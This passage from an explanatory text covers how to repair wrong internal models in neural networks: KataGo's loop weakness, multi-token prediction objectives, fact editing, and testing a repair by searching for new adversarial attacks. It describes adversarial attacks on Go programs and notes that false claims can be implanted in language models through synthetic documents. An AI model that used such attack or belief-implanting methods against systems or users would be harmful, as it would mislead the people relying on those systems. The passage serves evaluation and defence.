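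No one appears to have published a test of the loop attack on KataGo's newest networks. According to KataGo's training log, the first official version to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the project began switching its self-play to them in August. In the log, the project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but doesn't mention loops. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, so the change of design may not have removed it.

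Shin Jin-seo's widely reported win over KataGo in July 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Shin, the world's top player, won the match 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) attributes the deciding win to calm territorial play, not to a loop.

### Changing the training objective

A developer can also change what the network has to predict instead of adding examples of the error. For example, hiding intermediate states helped networks infer facts missing from their training data. *Multi-token prediction* makes a network predict several future tokens at each point, so it has to represent more than the next step requires. *Next-latent prediction*, proposed by Teoh and colleagues, makes a network predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. This should encourage the network to keep everything it needs for future predictions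 in a compact state.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how multi-token prediction can create a false link. If the training data contain the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, a network that also predicts two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a very small model, this strengthened the link from A to D because D also leads to E, even though the data never contain a step from A to D.

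They found the same tendency in transformers trained on maps with 100 places. On one map, a transformer trained to predict the next token gave legal moves a total probability of 0.995, while one trained to predict four tokens gave them 0.985. If each network sampled its moves from these probabilities, the chance of ten legal moves in a row would be 95 per cent for the first and 86 per cent for the second.

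The proposed remedy is to make the predicted internal states match the states the network reaches after reading the intervening moves. A further term pulls each prediction towards the network's representation of the correct future token. With both additions, the total probability the network assigned to legal moves on the small map rose to 0.990. This method resembles next-latent prediction, but the network has to predict several steps ahead without receiving the moves in between. The extra components are needed only during training, so they don't slow the finished network.

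Zhong and colleagues also tested the methods on the shortest-path taxi routes through Manhattan.

| What the network predicts | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, with the additions | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

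The accuracy of a linear probe for the taxi's current intersection also rose, from 92.6 per cent to 96.4 per cent with eight-token training and 96.7 per cent with the additions. But the networks became worse at distinguishing states, and the evidence for this loss is stronger than the evidence for the gains in compression and on detours. If the published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the full method's distinction precision fell by about 3.5 standard errors, while those gains were each about two. Zhong and colleagues write that their additions preserve or even improve distinction precision. The additions did raise it from 0.298 to 0.327 when the network predicted four tokens, but that is still below the score for ordinary training.

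These gains are small compared with the improvement in compression that Vafa and colleagues got by training on random walks instead of shortest paths. Predicting several tokens at once may even be harmful on random walks, since it lowered the compression score in Teoh and colleagues' experiments. For a route planner, training on more varied routes therefore looks like a better first repair than changing the objective, if the developer can get such routes.

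### Editing a stored fact

The narrowest repair is to edit a single fact by changing a few of the network's parameters so that it answers a particular question differently. This takes little work, but other answers may depend on the same fact. If an edit corrects a model that gives 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, the model should also recommend longer baking times and set a smart oven to the corrected temperature, while still giving the same temperature for pizza.

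Slocum and colleagues found that direct editing implanted false claims much less deeply than training on synthetic documents did. A correction may take hold more easily than a false claim, because it agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. Still, a correct answer to the question is poor evidence that the edit has also changed other outputs that depend on the edited fact.

### Checking a repair

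The check should start with fresh distinguishing cases, preferably written by someone who has not seen the examples used in the repair. Some of these cases should be of a kind missing from those examples. In Go, a developer could leave all large, oblong loops out of the repair data and test the program on those. Suppose the repaired program correctly judges 98 per cent of the loops it was trained on, 90 per cent of new loops of the same kinds, and 30 per cent of the oblong ones, about the same as before the repair. It has then learned to recognise certain loops, but the repair has not corrected the wrong internal model behind the error.

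The tester should next test consequences of the corrected belief in forms that the repair data did not include. A program that now evaluates a loop as in danger should also defend it, and should attack an opponent's loop in the same situation. If only the evaluation has changed, the repair has probably not reached the part of the system that chooses moves. The test should also include ordinary tasks and questions whose answers should not change, to show whether the repair has made anything else worse.

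A correction can hide an old error without removing it, just as people can keep old theories after instruction, so the tester should repeat these tests under harder conditions. For a Go program, harder conditions mean less search. Given at least 16 visits, the programs from the nine rounds of training usually beat the opponents they had trained against, but they remained vulnerable with extremely few. The network evidently still contained errors that search could correct.

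Searching for new failures needs the most computation. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences. Some attackers are worth starting from the last successful attack, to test whether a small variation defeats the repair. Others are worth starting from a much earlier stage, since the gift attack came from an early-stage opponent. Running the successful attacks on the unrepaired system as well shows which failures the repair introduced.

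The tester should record how much effort the easiest successful attack took, since a repair can be useful without stopping every attack. Later attackers may need far less, because once someone has found a simple method, others can copy it with almost no effort, as the Go expert did after studying the opponent's games.

Finally, the tester should repeat the internal tests that led to the diagnosis, including control edits of equal size. Each part of the system needs its own test. Beckmann and colleagues found that TaxiGPT represented legal moves and the direction of the destination well earlier in training than its precise position, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. A change in the expected place also does not prove that the repair worked. In KataGo, training on loops changed the units at layer 26 in much the same way as breaking a loop does, yet new opponents still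 beat networks trained this way.

A patch that covers only known cases may be good enough where nobody is looking for others. The Go club could test the patched program on loops from real games and stop there if it evaluates them correctly. The website has to expect players to try new variants. A few lines of ordinary code can detect when the program has lost a large loop, so the website could withhold the prize in those games until a person has reviewed them. This check would catch loops of every shape, but not the gift attack.
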